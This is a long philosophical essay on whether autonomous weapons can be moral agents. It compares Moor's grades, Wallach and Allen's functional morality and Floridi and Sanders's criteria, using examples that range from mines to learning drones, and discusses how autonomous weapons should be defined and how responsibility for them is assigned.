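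The term "functional morality" fits the autopilot awkwardly, because Wallach and Allen define it as a capacity and unpredictability creates only the need for that capacity. An engineer who removes the crew from an aircraft and sends it somewhere new increases its autonomy but not its moral sensitivity, so the aircraft has less functional morality than it needs. Treating high autonomy as a sign of moral progress would therefore get their scheme backwards, and some later work comes close to doing so. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging language models as artificial moral agents, lists "functional autonomy" among the traits they should have, and defines it as performing complex moral tasks and adapting to new situations without constant oversight.

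Engineers can remedy the shortage by making the machine more sensitive, or its users can give it less freedom. Wallach allows for both in his article. If there are limits to how well people can develop or manage such machines, he writes, they should intervene more in the machines' decisions.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Fabio Fossa suggests thinking of these machines as "morally sensitive autonomous tools", whose morality lies entirely with the people who make and use them. Yale Scientific describes only operational morality in this way. If Fossa is right, crossing the threshold changes how a tool works but gives it no moral agency.

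### Where the scheme parts from Moor's

Moor classes the autopilot as an implicit ethical agent, like a cockpit warning device, and the medical adviser as an explicit one. Wallach and Allen credit both with some functional morality. The autopilot qualifies because it does so much by itself, and the adviser because it is sensitive to ethical considerations, though it does little by itself.

"Functional" therefore cannot be a synonym for "explicit", although Wallach says in his Carnegie Council talk that he and Allen used "functional morality" for explicit moral decision-making. That description fits the adviser but not the autopilot. The schemes are better used together, because Moor's grade indicates whether a machine does any ethical reasoning, while the two axes show how much unsupervised power it has and whether its sensitivity matches that power. For a weapon, the obvious danger is high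 autonomy with low sensitivity, which Moor's label "implicit" would not reveal.

### Principles, examples, or both

Engineers have three broad ways to build functional morality. In a top-down design, they program the machine to apply an ethical theory or a set of rules. Allen began with this approach. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), he recalls that he first asked whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed.

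Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Machines* describes a working example by Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), who drew on studies of trolley problems. In these problems, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes at the cost of one life. People of different backgrounds widely agree about these cases, and Pereira and Saptawijaya found their judgements consistent with the principle of double effect. Under that principle, someone may switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, because that death is a side effect, but may not push a man into its path, because his death is the means of stopping it. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the principle as a logic program for an agent that looks ahead to the results of its options. The reviewer thinks this undercuts Wallach and Allen's doubts about top-down design. The program shows that a machine can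 apply a subtle principle, but a trolley problem comes with the relevant facts already stated. In an open setting, the machine would first have to work out who was in danger and which deaths were side effects.

Bottom-up designs let the machine learn instead of giving it principles. Marcello Guarini trained a simple neural network to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable from short descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved", with mixed results. Wallach concludes that such a network would probably also need top-down principles, both to be accurate and to give any reason for its verdicts. Allen and colleagues note that childhood is also a learning process and does not reliably produce good people.

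The Andersons' adviser is a hybrid. Its designers supplied a set of prima facie duties, which can give way to one another, and the program used a learning method to apply them to questions of consent. In his article, Wallach calls it promising but doubts that it would cope with the nuances of complex cases. Wallach and Allen favour hybrids in general. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Moral Machines*, their model is virtue ethics, in which people can name the virtues beforehand but have to acquire them by practice.

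The choice between these designs is still open. In a doctoral thesis at Lund University (2025), Stenseke argues for building moral machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices they will be part of. Large language models already combine the approaches to some extent, since they learn mostly from examples and some developers also train them on written principles.

### Graff's argument from moral sensitivity

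In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Joris Graff (2024) argues that none of this will produce a machine with full moral competence. He draws on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum. They hold that a competent moral agent needs moral sensitivity, a practical skill of seeing which features of a situation matter and how. Nobody can write this skill down as a set of rules, because situations differ in too many ways.

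If so, top-down machines are too rigid, since they have only a set of rules. Graff's objection to bottom-up machines is that examples do not determine how a learner should generalise from them. Humans generalise in roughly the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, including common needs, reactions and practices. A machine that lacks this background may draw the wrong lesson. For instance, a program trained on pictures of surrendering soldiers might learn to look for raised hands, and miss a wounded man who has dropped his rifle but cannot lift his arms.

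Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that morality consists of principles, had accepted the first half of this reasoning years earlier but not the second. Replying to Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he observed that no general criteria settle whether someone was negligent, which is why American tort law leaves the question to juries. Yet he thought neural networks might learn from past cases much as children do, and that engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another. Allen largely agreed about principles, which he regarded as useful rules of thumb, but he did not think this was a reason to stop trying to build machines with more limited abilities.

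Dancy and Graff therefore disagree about learning, and experience with learning machines is more relevant to that disagreement than philosophy is. Language models are trained on a far larger record of human life than Guarini's network was, so they may learn more of the shared background than Graff expects. But success on familiar cases would not answer Graff's worry, which is about unfamiliar ones. Hybrids have the same problem, because a rule can correct a bad generalisation only if the machine detects that the rule applies.

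Graff accepts that there could be artificial moral agents in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less. For example, people expect a benefits office to apply published rules to everyone alike, and they might complain if an official relied on personal sensitivity to each applicant's case.

### Is combat a restricted public domain?

There is a good case that a lethal weapon would need no more than functional morality. States have publicly agreed on a written code for combat, and armies train soldiers to follow it whatever their private moral views. Rules of engagement narrow the choices further. In his 2013 slides, Wallach associates this rule-based approach with Ronald Arkin, who hopes that robots following the laws of war and the rules of engagement could behave more morally than human soldiers.

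The same slides also contain the case for saying no. Wallach distinguishes implementing norms from "framing problems", in which a machine must recognise that a situation is ethically significant, pick out the essential information, judge whether it has enough, and know when it has considered everything necessary. His example is telling a combatant from a non-combatant. A published code doesn't solve these problems, because it forbids attacks on civilians without explaining how to recognise them. Critics add that judgement in war can't be codified at all.

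Combat is public in Graff's sense, but only some of it is restricted. The designers of a ship's anti-missile gun may be able to keep the gun in the operational region. In Arkin's convoy case, the commander can plan around the hospital but not the taxi. A machine that had to judge the taxi without human help would need functional morality in a setting that is no longer restricted.

Wallach called for a principle that machines must not make "decisions" that result in human deaths. He argued that machines are unpredictable and impossible to control fully, and that responsibility is difficult to assign. In his scheme, unpredictability also creates the need for functional morality, but for lethal weapons he chose to limit the machine's freedom instead. He thought that once such a limit was in place, people could discuss when a machine is really an extension of human will and intention.

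## Morality without a mind

Moor reserves his top grade for agents with consciousness and free will, and Wallach and Allen grade machines partly by how sensitive they are to moral considerations. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders require none of these. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, which they call "mind-less morality". They leave open whether machines have minds and look only at what a machine observably does.

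*Artificial agents and their moral nature* (Floridi, 2014) restates the argument and explains its motive. Since the 1960s, environmental ethics has greatly enlarged the class of things that people can wrong, but the class of things that can do wrong has hardly grown. Business ethics added companies to the second class, but only because their conduct could still be traced back to people. Floridi thinks this approach no longer works for programs that act independently of their makers.

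### Choosing what to observe

The argument depends on levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and an observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of the feature it stands for. Floridi illustrates this with an overheard conversation. Anne, who may buy the thing under discussion, mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine is not the original one. Carole, an economist, says its market value is stable. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes it correctly at a different level. The method comes from scientific modelling, where a model's variables stand for observable features and the model omits everything else. Its terminology draws partly on formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and analyse systems. Floridi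 and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, note that computer scientists relate levels to one another so that layered systems work correctly.

Floridi thinks people disagree about what counts as an agent because they rely on different observables without saying so. If we record only whether something affects its surroundings, a man called Jan is no different from an earthquake, so either both are agents or neither is. Hardly anyone would call an earthquake an agent, so we must be leaving out too much. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether something is an agent until we have said what we are observing. Alan Turing had treated intelligence similarly. He fixed a setting, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do in it, without defining intelligence.

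### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders treat a system as a set of states with transition rules for moving between them. At a given level, the system is an agent if it has three properties.

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other. Formally, some of its transitions take input or produce output.
- Autonomy: the system can change state without directly responding to input. It therefore needs at least two states and some internal transitions.
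- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change its transition rules.

Suppose a system in state *s* receives input *x* and moves to state *f*(*s*, *x*). The system is autonomous if *s* can also change without input. It is adaptive if experience can change the rule *f*, so that the same state and input later lead to a different state.

Autonomy in this sense requires so little that a wall clock has it, because its hands move without anyone prompting them. Whether a thing has any of the three properties also depends on how long we watch it. A rock does not interact with anything during thirty seconds of video, but it would if we could observe centuries of erosion.

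### A camera at a depot gate

The same device can be an agent at one level and not at another. In a hypothetical example, a camera watches the gate of a military depot and gives each approaching vehicle a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If the score exceeds a stored number, T, the camera raises an alarm and armed guards stop the driver. T starts at 60. When the guards report that a driver was innocent, the program adds 5 to T, and when they report an intruder the camera missed, it subtracts 10. Every minute, an internal timer turns the camera towards the fence and back.

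On Monday a baker's van scores 62 and sets off the alarm. The guards report a mistake, so the threshold T rises to 65. On Tuesday the van scores 62 again and drives in without setting off the alarm.

| Level | What observers record | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single visit | One score, the alarm, the camera's direction | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weekly log | All scores, alarms, camera movements and guards' reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
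| Engineer's view | Everything in the log, plus T and the program | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone reading the weekly log finds that the same score produced an alarm on Monday but none on Tuesday, after the guards had reported a mistake. At that level, the camera has changed its rule. But the engineer knows that the rule is the same, because the program still compares the score with T and adjusts T in the same way. Only the value of T has changed, which is a change of state.

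Floridi's chapter makes the same point with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. Menace picks beads at random. After a loss, one bead is removed for each move it made, while after a win those beads are quadrupled. A spectator at a tournament would see the machine learn to play, but someone who looked inside the boxes would find only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads.

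The chapter is not quite consistent about adaptability. According to its definition, adaptability may follow from the other two properties if the rules are part of a system's visible state. But in the Menace example, making the stored rule visible removes adaptability. The rest of the argument follows the Menace example.

### Good and evil by numbers

Floridi defines a moral agent as an agent that can cause moral good or evil. He imagines watching two carers, H and W, on a hospital's security video. Both take in information about a patient, choose between treatments, and revise their methods based on past successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other a machine, but the video does not show which. Floridi argues that if we cannot tell them apart at this level, we have to count both as moral agents.

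A threshold function then determines whether an agent is good or evil. It takes the values of all the observables and returns a number, and people agree in advance on a tolerance for that number. The agent is evil if any action pushes the number above the tolerance, and good otherwise. For the gate camera, the function might be the number of innocent drivers stopped per hundred vehicles, with a tolerance of 3. If the guards stop 2 innocent drivers in the first hundred vehicles and 5 in the next hundred, the camera is good after the first hundred and evil after the second.

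In this procedure, the people who choose the function and the tolerance make the moral judgement. The function above ignores intruders, so a camera that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score of zero. If each missed intruder added 10 points, the same camera would become evil the first time it missed one. Floridi changed his own standard for email filters in a similar way. He and Sanders first counted a filter as bad if it misplaced any message. Later he thought it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of errors, because such filters keep adapting. A filter that misplaces one message in a thousand is evil by the earlier standard but could be good by the later one.

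### Censure in place of blame

Floridi admits that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app, but he argues that the app, like the search-and-rescue dog, can still be a moral agent. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible for what they do. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, and he was accountable for those evils but not to blame.

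Floridi proposes a graded series of measures in place of blame. People would first monitor and modify the agent, which for software amounts to maintenance. If necessary, they would move it to a disconnected part of the network, and as a last resort they would delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already treat infected files similarly. He also thinks professional codes could supply standards for artificial agents. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code contains sixteen guidelines for ethical behaviour, and he finds all of them make sense for software except, perhaps, the duty to improve public understanding of computing.

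Floridi says that re-engineering a program no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river that floods. But people raise riverbanks and recall dangerous toasters without calling rivers or toasters moral agents, which raises the question of what the label adds. Floridi answers that it frees people from having to find a guilty human no matter what, which can be impossible when several teams, purchased components and the software's own learning all contributed to a result.

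The label may also make it too easy to stop looking for the people responsible. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) describes an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are "agentic", because doing so can shift blame from developers to opaque neural networks. Floridi's distinction does not require this shift, since he never says that the machine deserves blame. But a company or an army might not observe the distinction after an accident.

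### A source of evil with no licence to kill

Suppose the depot connects its camera to a gun, and the gun kills the baker. Philosophers have traditionally divided evils into moral ones, such as torture, which come from human agency, and natural ones, such as earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, argue that autonomous programs have revealed a new, hybrid kind. The baker's death could be an example, since people built and armed the gun but nobody chose the baker as a target. At the level of the weekly log, the gun is a moral agent and the source of an evil. Whether or not the gun has a mind, the depot could retrain it, disconnect it or delete its software without supposing that it is responsible.

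Counting as a moral agent in this theory does not give the gun permission to kill. The term means something that can be a source of good or evil, so H qualifies by killing the patient just as W does by curing her. Email filters and companies also qualify, and nobody concludes from this that they may kill people. Permission to attack depends on authority and on a justification for the particular attack, neither of which the three criteria assess.

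A gun that stays within the threshold's tolerance counts as morally good, but an army can't conclude from this that it may use the gun. A tolerance can be an error rate, while humanitarian law applies to each attack separately. If the tolerance is two per thousand, a gun that wrongly shoots one civilian for every thousand vehicles counts as good, but that doesn't make the shooting lawful. A tolerance of zero would avoid this problem, but the gun would then count as evil for reasonable mistakes that the law excuses in a human soldier. People would have to justify either tolerance before an army could appeal to it.

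### Who chooses the level?

If agency depends on a level of abstraction, people may choose the level that gives them the verdict they want. The maker of the gate camera could cite the engineer's view when selling the camera as a predictable tool, and the weekly log after an accident, when it helps to have an agent other than the company. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that no level is natural, and that the level Floridi and Sanders use is too artificial and simple to characterise morality.

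Floridi replies that people can criticise levels and compare them by how informative and coherent they are and how much they explain. He also thinks the right level depends on the user's situation. Users of early software could read the code, whereas most people now download programs whose code they never see, so a level that hides the code is appropriate for them. This second point is weak because it would let a company turn its product into an agent by keeping the code secret, much as the floor cleaner in Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' scheme changed its grade when the manufacturer withdrew a promise. People investigating a wrongful killing would also want to read the code, and at a level that shows it there might be no artificial agent to hold accountable.

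Floridi has a better reply. He requires any level suitable for judging moral agency to count ordinary human beings as moral agents. A complete record of Jan's brain might show that he too learns through a fixed physical process that changes stored values. If so, the level that disqualifies the camera would also disqualify Jan. Floridi does not claim to know whether science could describe a human being this way, but the possibility is a reason to compare people and machines at the same level, instead of comparing a person's behaviour with a machine's code. This argument does not show that the three criteria capture what matters morally at that level.

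### Action without intention

Deborah Johnson and Kenneth Himma object that the theory lacks an account of action. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Johnson argues that behaviour counts as action only when an intention to act is among its causes. Computers have internal states that cause their behaviour, but they do not form intentions. They do carry the purposes of their designers and users, so she regards them as parts of human moral action rather than neutral objects. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma also starts from the standard view that mental states distinguish an action from a mere event, and he concludes that an artificial moral agent would have to be conscious.

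This objection is still current. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) points out that philosophers commonly explain action in terms of an agent's beliefs and desires, and that AI agents are not known to have mental states of the traditional kind. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature, including recent work by Floridi, assumes that artificial systems can act but does not examine how that is possible.

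Floridi replies that observers have no direct access to anyone's intentions, human or artificial, so a test that depends on intentions would be speculative. In the preface to *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he lists intentionality among the "very foggy ideas" that ethics relies on too much. He accepts that intentions matter, but only later, when we ask whether an agent is responsible.

That postponement causes problems in war. Two gunners could fire identical shells at a bridge and kill the same villagers. One wants to stop tanks from crossing. The other wants the villagers dead and uses the tanks as a pretext. A record of their movements and the results would be the same, but only the second gunner targeted civilians, which the rule of distinction forbids. His intention helps determine which act he committed, as well as how much we should blame him.

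Floridi could answer that a fuller set of observables would separate the gunners. If the villagers had left that morning, the first gunner would still have fired and the second would not. Engineers could run the same test on a weapon by removing the civilians from its sensor data and checking whether it still attacked. Floridi allows for levels that include goal-directed behaviour, but he leaves goals out of his basic criteria because machines can have them too, so they would not distinguish H from W. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out the omission and adds normativity as a condition in its own account of agency.

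The test would show a weapon's effective target, which is what its operators most need to know. Johnson and Himma could accept the result and still deny that the weapon intended anything. They would then disagree with Floridi about whether a machine can perform the act of killing or is only a means by which people kill.

### Designers and their tables

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue that designers remain responsible. They compare the user's view of an artificial agent with its designer's view, and describe the agent's program as a table that controls its behaviour. If the agent cannot modify its table, the designer can distinguish it from a human being. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. At the other extreme, an agent can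 modify its whole table and has machine counterparts of learning and intentionality. They argue that its designer retains strong moral responsibility even if the agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

Floridi can accept much of this. He holds the creators of artificial agents responsible for those agents and the environments they put them in, and nothing in his theory makes a designer less responsible because a machine is accountable. But he rejects the view that at least one human can always be found accountable for what software does. Grodzinsky and colleagues' argument is strongest when an identifiable designer chose to let the table change. It is harder to apply to a product with hundreds of contributors, none of whom made that choice alone.

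### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) has since applied these ideas to language models. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. In his view, language models do not think, reason or understand, but they can still act successfully and learn to do better. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so more successfully.

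In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, he compares AI with a dishwasher. A visitor can't tell from clean plates whether a person or a machine washed them, even though the two processes have little in common. He also imagines a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens*. Spectators see the picture appear and assume that the machine recognises the sky and the buildings. But the machine works on the other side of a transparent screen, where the pieces are blank, and fits them together by shape alone.

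This account still holds that agency does not require a mind and that learning separates agents from waves and earthquakes. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that Floridi now uses the term "Artificial Agency" for a type of agency distinct from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intentionality. His emphasis has moved from what makes an agent good or evil to what kind of agent AI is.

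In 2004 Floridi and Sanders set aside the question of whether machines have mental states, but Floridi now says that AI understands nothing. Watching its behaviour cannot establish this. The dishwasher example shows that good results do not prove understanding, but for the same reason they do not disprove it. In the jigsaw example, we know that the pieces are blank only because Floridi tells us what is on the machine's side of the screen. To show that language models are in the same position, he needs evidence about how they work, at a lower level of abstraction than the one at which he calls them agents. In 2023 he cited their mistakes in simple logic and arithmetic, but those mistakes are weak evidence about later models.

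*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* takes nearly the opposite view. It denies that language models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents, since an agent in the narrower sense is something that things can be "up to". The mind-less morality of 2004 requires only that a system interact, change state by itself and learn, so it does not depend on whether Floridi's later claim that AI understands nothing is true.

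## Where real weapons fall on the three scales

The same weapon sometimes ranks very differently on the three scales. The six cases below range from a buried explosive with no electronics to a human being.

### Six ways of selecting a target

A pressure mine explodes when something heavy enough rests on it. The soldiers who lay it choose the place, and its designers choose the trigger weight. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) classes the mine as merely automatic, because it pursues no goal and only reacts to its trigger.

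The US Navy's Phalanx gun searches the sky around a ship by radar and fires at objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* explains that missile interceptors need automated responses because the threats arrive so fast. A person may supervise the Phalanx, but according to *Warfare* the machine monitors and reacts far better than its supervisor can.

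The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, picks up radar transmissions and dives onto a source that matches its stored list of enemy radars.

The Turkish Kargu-2 is a small armed drone whose maker has advertised target recognition by machine learning. Such a system learns from example images what a target looks like, then scores new camera images for their resemblance to it. It is uncertain whether anyone used the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon in Libya in 2020. UN experts wrote in a 2021 report that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not document a particular strike in which a drone had chosen its own target. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to approve each attack. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) goes further than this evidence when he cites the UN report as saying that a Kargu-2 identified, tracked and attacked soldiers in Libya without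 human intervention.

A drone with an ethical governor exists only as a prototype. Its targeting software proposes attacks, and the governor blocks any that would break an encoded constraint.

A human soldier selects a target using what she sees, her training, her orders and the rules of engagement, and she can refuse to fire.

### The six cases compared

Floridi and Sanders's criteria apply only at a stated level of abstraction. At the level used for the table, observers record what each weapon detects, how it moves and what it attacks during a single deployment.

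| Weapon | Moor's grade | Autonomy (Wallach and Allen) | Moral sensitivity (Wallach and Allen) | Floridi and Sanders's criteria met | Moral agent in their sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Ethical-impact | Slight, but lasting for years | None | Interactivity | No |
| Ship-defence gun | Implicit | High, within a narrow task | Low | Interactivity, autonomy | No |
| Radar-hunting munition | Ethical-impact, or implicit if it has limits meant to protect people | High | None or low | Interactivity, autonomy | No |
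| Learning drone | Implicit at most | High | Low | Interactivity, autonomy, and adaptability if it learns in use | Only if it learns in use |
| Drone with ethical governor | Explicit, in a narrow field | High | Moderate, within its encoded rules | Interactivity, autonomy | No |
| Human soldier | Full | High, within her orders | High | All three | Yes |

A mine's classification depends on its design and the reasons for it. An anti-tank mine that does not explode under a person's weight is still an ethical-impact agent if its designers set the trigger weight high only to save the mine for tanks, because no ethical consideration went into the design. A timer that disarmed the mine after a month, to protect farmers, would make it an implicit ethical agent. The timer would also give it autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense, since the mine would then change state without anyone touching it.

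The mine does not have operational morality on Wallach and Allen's scheme, because its designers have not foreseen the situations it will meet. They know exactly how it will respond, but they cannot know who will step on it in twenty years. It doesn't have functional morality either, because it can detect only weight.

The ship's gun, the Phalanx, counts as an implicit ethical agent because it has built-in safety limits, such as stops that prevent it from firing into its own ship. It fails the adaptability test only because the observers record which objects it attacks and not how it aims. The gun tracks its own shells by radar and corrects its aim as it fires, so observers who recorded the shells and the aim, but not the stored correction, could count it as adaptable, like the gate camera.

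Grading the drone with a governor as "explicit" is generous. The governor represents legal constraints and derives a verdict from them, which is more than a cash machine does. But an explicit agent should also resolve conflicts between principles, and checking against a fixed list of prohibitions does not do that. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call such a vehicle implicit. Moor allows one machine to have more than one grade, so the drone could be implicit in how it avoids hitting the ground and explicit in how it vets attacks.

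*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* quotes the US Defense Science Board, which wrote in a 2012 report that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

### Why the learning drone is at most implicit

Miller would not place the learning drone in the explicit grade, whatever its engineers did. He argues that AI systems cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence or mercy, so engineers can only give them non-moral proxies. His example is a rule to shoot only at bipeds that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to other bipeds. A drone that learned to kill fewer innocent people would follow its proxies better without gaining any moral discernment.

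Miller also thinks that engineers will probably never find proxies that reliably match moral properties, because moral properties do not reduce to physical ones. This reasoning is weak, because irreducible moral properties could still have reliable physical signs. A soldier judging whether a man is surrendering has only sights and sounds to go on too, and she is often right. Miller's observation that nobody has yet found such proxies, despite strenuous efforts, is better evidence for his view.

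The drone's place in the table does not depend on Miller being right. Moor thought that a neural network might one day acquire ethical insights through training, but a network trained only to recognise military vehicles does not need to represent surrender or excessive harm. The drone is an implicit ethical agent if a fixed boundary keeps it away from a village, and otherwise it is only an ethical-impact agent.

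### A moral agent that does no moral reasoning

Suppose a drone of this kind keeps learning in flight. It attacks a truck under a tarpaulin, and its operator reports that the truck was a wooden decoy. The drone revises its recogniser and flies past the next truck of that shape. It has interacted with its surroundings, followed a search path without prompting, and changed its rule for selecting targets. Its attacks can also do good or evil, so it is a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. It is still at most an implicit ethical agent, because it has learned only to avoid wasting ammunition on decoys.

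By contrast, the drone with a governor can apply encoded legal rules to a proposed attack, but it is not a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense because neither its targeting software nor its rules change during the mission.

The three schemes measure different things, so these results do not contradict each other. Moor's grades depend largely on what a machine represents and reasons about internally. Wallach and Allen's boundary between operational and functional morality depends on what the designers can foresee. Floridi and Sanders's criteria depend on how the machine looks to an observer at a chosen level of abstraction.

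The criteria are also fairly easy to meet. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet them, as part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to organisms.

Adaptability may even be a legal defect in a weapon. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful, and it forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that a weapon that learned in the field almost certainly could not pass the necessary tests, because it might change its own program after being tested. This may be too strong, since engineers might be able to guarantee limits on what the weapon could learn. Still, the legal risk gives armies a reason to switch learning off.

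Miller suggests stopping a weapon from learning during a mission, to make it more predictable. A drone restricted in this way would still recognise trucks as well as it did at takeoff, but it would no longer be a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. If engineers let it update between missions, observers with records of several missions might count it as a moral agent again.

### Should a definition call the weapon an agent?

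The word "agent" has also caused a dispute over how to define autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The United Kingdom's definition reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing system could do this, so Britain could say it had no plans for autonomous weapons while it developed increasingly independent weapons. The British government has since replaced that definition.

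Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a definition of autonomous weapons that was neutral about whether they are acceptable. They define one as an "artificial agent" that can, at a minimum, change its own internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change its transition rules, an idea they take from Floridi and Sanders. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention. This definition covers rule-based and learning weapons but excludes the pressure mine.

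Lundgren and Wood object that agency implies being able to take responsibility for one's choices, so only science-fiction machines would qualify. They add that a human clone might count as an artificial agent, and that it would be wrong to class a clone as a weapon.

The objection about responsibility depends on "agent" meaning something close to Moor's full ethical agent. Taddeo and Blanchard use the word in a technical sense that does not imply responsibility, so the objection does not show that their definition fails as a technical one. But Lundgren and Wood mainly test the definition against common usage. Their case is stronger there, because a lawyer or commander who reads "agent" in a treaty may well take it to mean someone who can be held responsible for an attack.

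Other recent writers use the word in several senses. Miller calls a weapon's AI a "controlling agent" if it can choose among options, correct its actions through feedback and work with some independence, but he denies that it can be morally responsible. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) separates legal agency from moral agency. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent, but he allows that one could become a legal agent, as a corporation already is.

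Lundgren and Wood also argue that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is not neutral, because it includes capacities that would make every autonomous weapon illegal. But the definition says only that a weapon "may" be able to change its transition rules. It does require that a weapon be able to change its internal states without another agent's intervention, but a ship's gun does this whenever it moves from searching to tracking. Taddeo and Blanchard are partly responsible for the misreading, since they insist that definitions should mention adaptability and criticise the American and ICRC definitions for omitting it.

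Lundgren and Wood's own basic definition avoids the word "agent". It is close to the ICRC's, but it specifies a "machine-based" weapon, to exclude soldiers and combat dogs, and adds "if properly functioning", so that the rules still cover a broken weapon. They report that the expert group at the Geneva weapons talks agreed on a similar definition in 2026, limited to weapons that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. They consider even this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

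The definition is better without the word "agent". If a treaty covered only weapons that reached some grade of moral agency, it would exclude weapons below that grade, which may be the ones that most need rules. A definition should identify the weapons under discussion without settling how much moral agency they have or ought to have.

### Which scales could state a requirement?

Floridi and Sanders's criteria would be a poor requirement for lethal use. They would exclude a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water, because the gun does not learn which targets to attack, and they would admit a drone that learned in flight to attack the wrong people. Their threshold function could express a limit on errors, but an army could apply the same limit to a weapon that was not an agent.

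Moor's grades could be used to write a clear rule, such as "Only an explicit ethical agent may select human targets", or a stricter one that requires a full ethical agent. Of the six cases, the first rule would admit the soldier and perhaps the drone with a governor, while the second would admit only the soldier. Neither rule sets a standard for the agent's judgements, so a governor with badly written constraints could pass the first.

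Such a rule would also have to specify which decisions it covers. Lundgren and Wood recommend describing a weapon's autonomy separately for each stage of an attack: finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. A drone that only tracks a truck chosen by a person does much less on its own than one that finds the truck itself. Lundgren and Wood also separate weapons designed to attack people from those designed to attack objects, partly because machines are generally better at recognising a type of vehicle than at telling whether a person is a combatant.

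Wallach and Allen's axes can be used to set a requirement that varies with the task. A weapon must have enough moral sensitivity for the situations its users leave it to handle. A ship's gun with almost no sensitivity could meet this requirement on the open sea but fail it in a harbour where small aircraft pass overhead. The learning drone would fail it in a town. But the axes have no units, and Wallach and Allen do not say how much sensitivity a drone would need to deal with a taxi parked beside a convoy.

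## The view that a weapon need not be a moral agent because people decide

Some philosophers and engineers reject the assumption behind the requirements considered so far, that a weapon must have some degree of moral agency before anyone may use it to kill. They think a weapon only carries out decisions that people have already made, so its degree of moral agency matters no more than a rifle's would. Others accept that a weapon should have moral safeguards but think fixed limits are enough, as long as people make the moral decision themselves.

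### Agent or instrument

The philosopher Michael Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a short version of his journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, defends the claim that people decide. He is answering a common objection to autonomous weapons. According to this objection, an army can fight ethically only if we can hold someone responsible for the harm it does, and nobody should use an autonomous weapon because we cannot fairly blame the programmers or the commanders for what it does, and we cannot blame the weapon.

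Robillard replies that the objection is incoherent because it assumes that the weapon makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them. If a weapon can guide itself by moral reasons and bear responsibility, he argues, it should share the blame. If it can't, the decisions belong to the people who designed, approved and used it. They are to blame for a death they should have foreseen, but a death that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like one caused by an undetectable fault in a shell.

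He compares an autonomous weapon to an institution. In his view, it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers carry out a set of decision procedures. An office could pick targets by passing a form from desk to desk. One clerk records a vehicle's speed, another compares its outline with a chart, and a third stamps the form "attack" if both entries fall within limits that a general has approved. None of the clerks chose the driver who dies, but we would not conclude that the office had a will of its own. We would ask who wrote the procedure and who approved the limits, and we should ask the same if software replaces the clerks.

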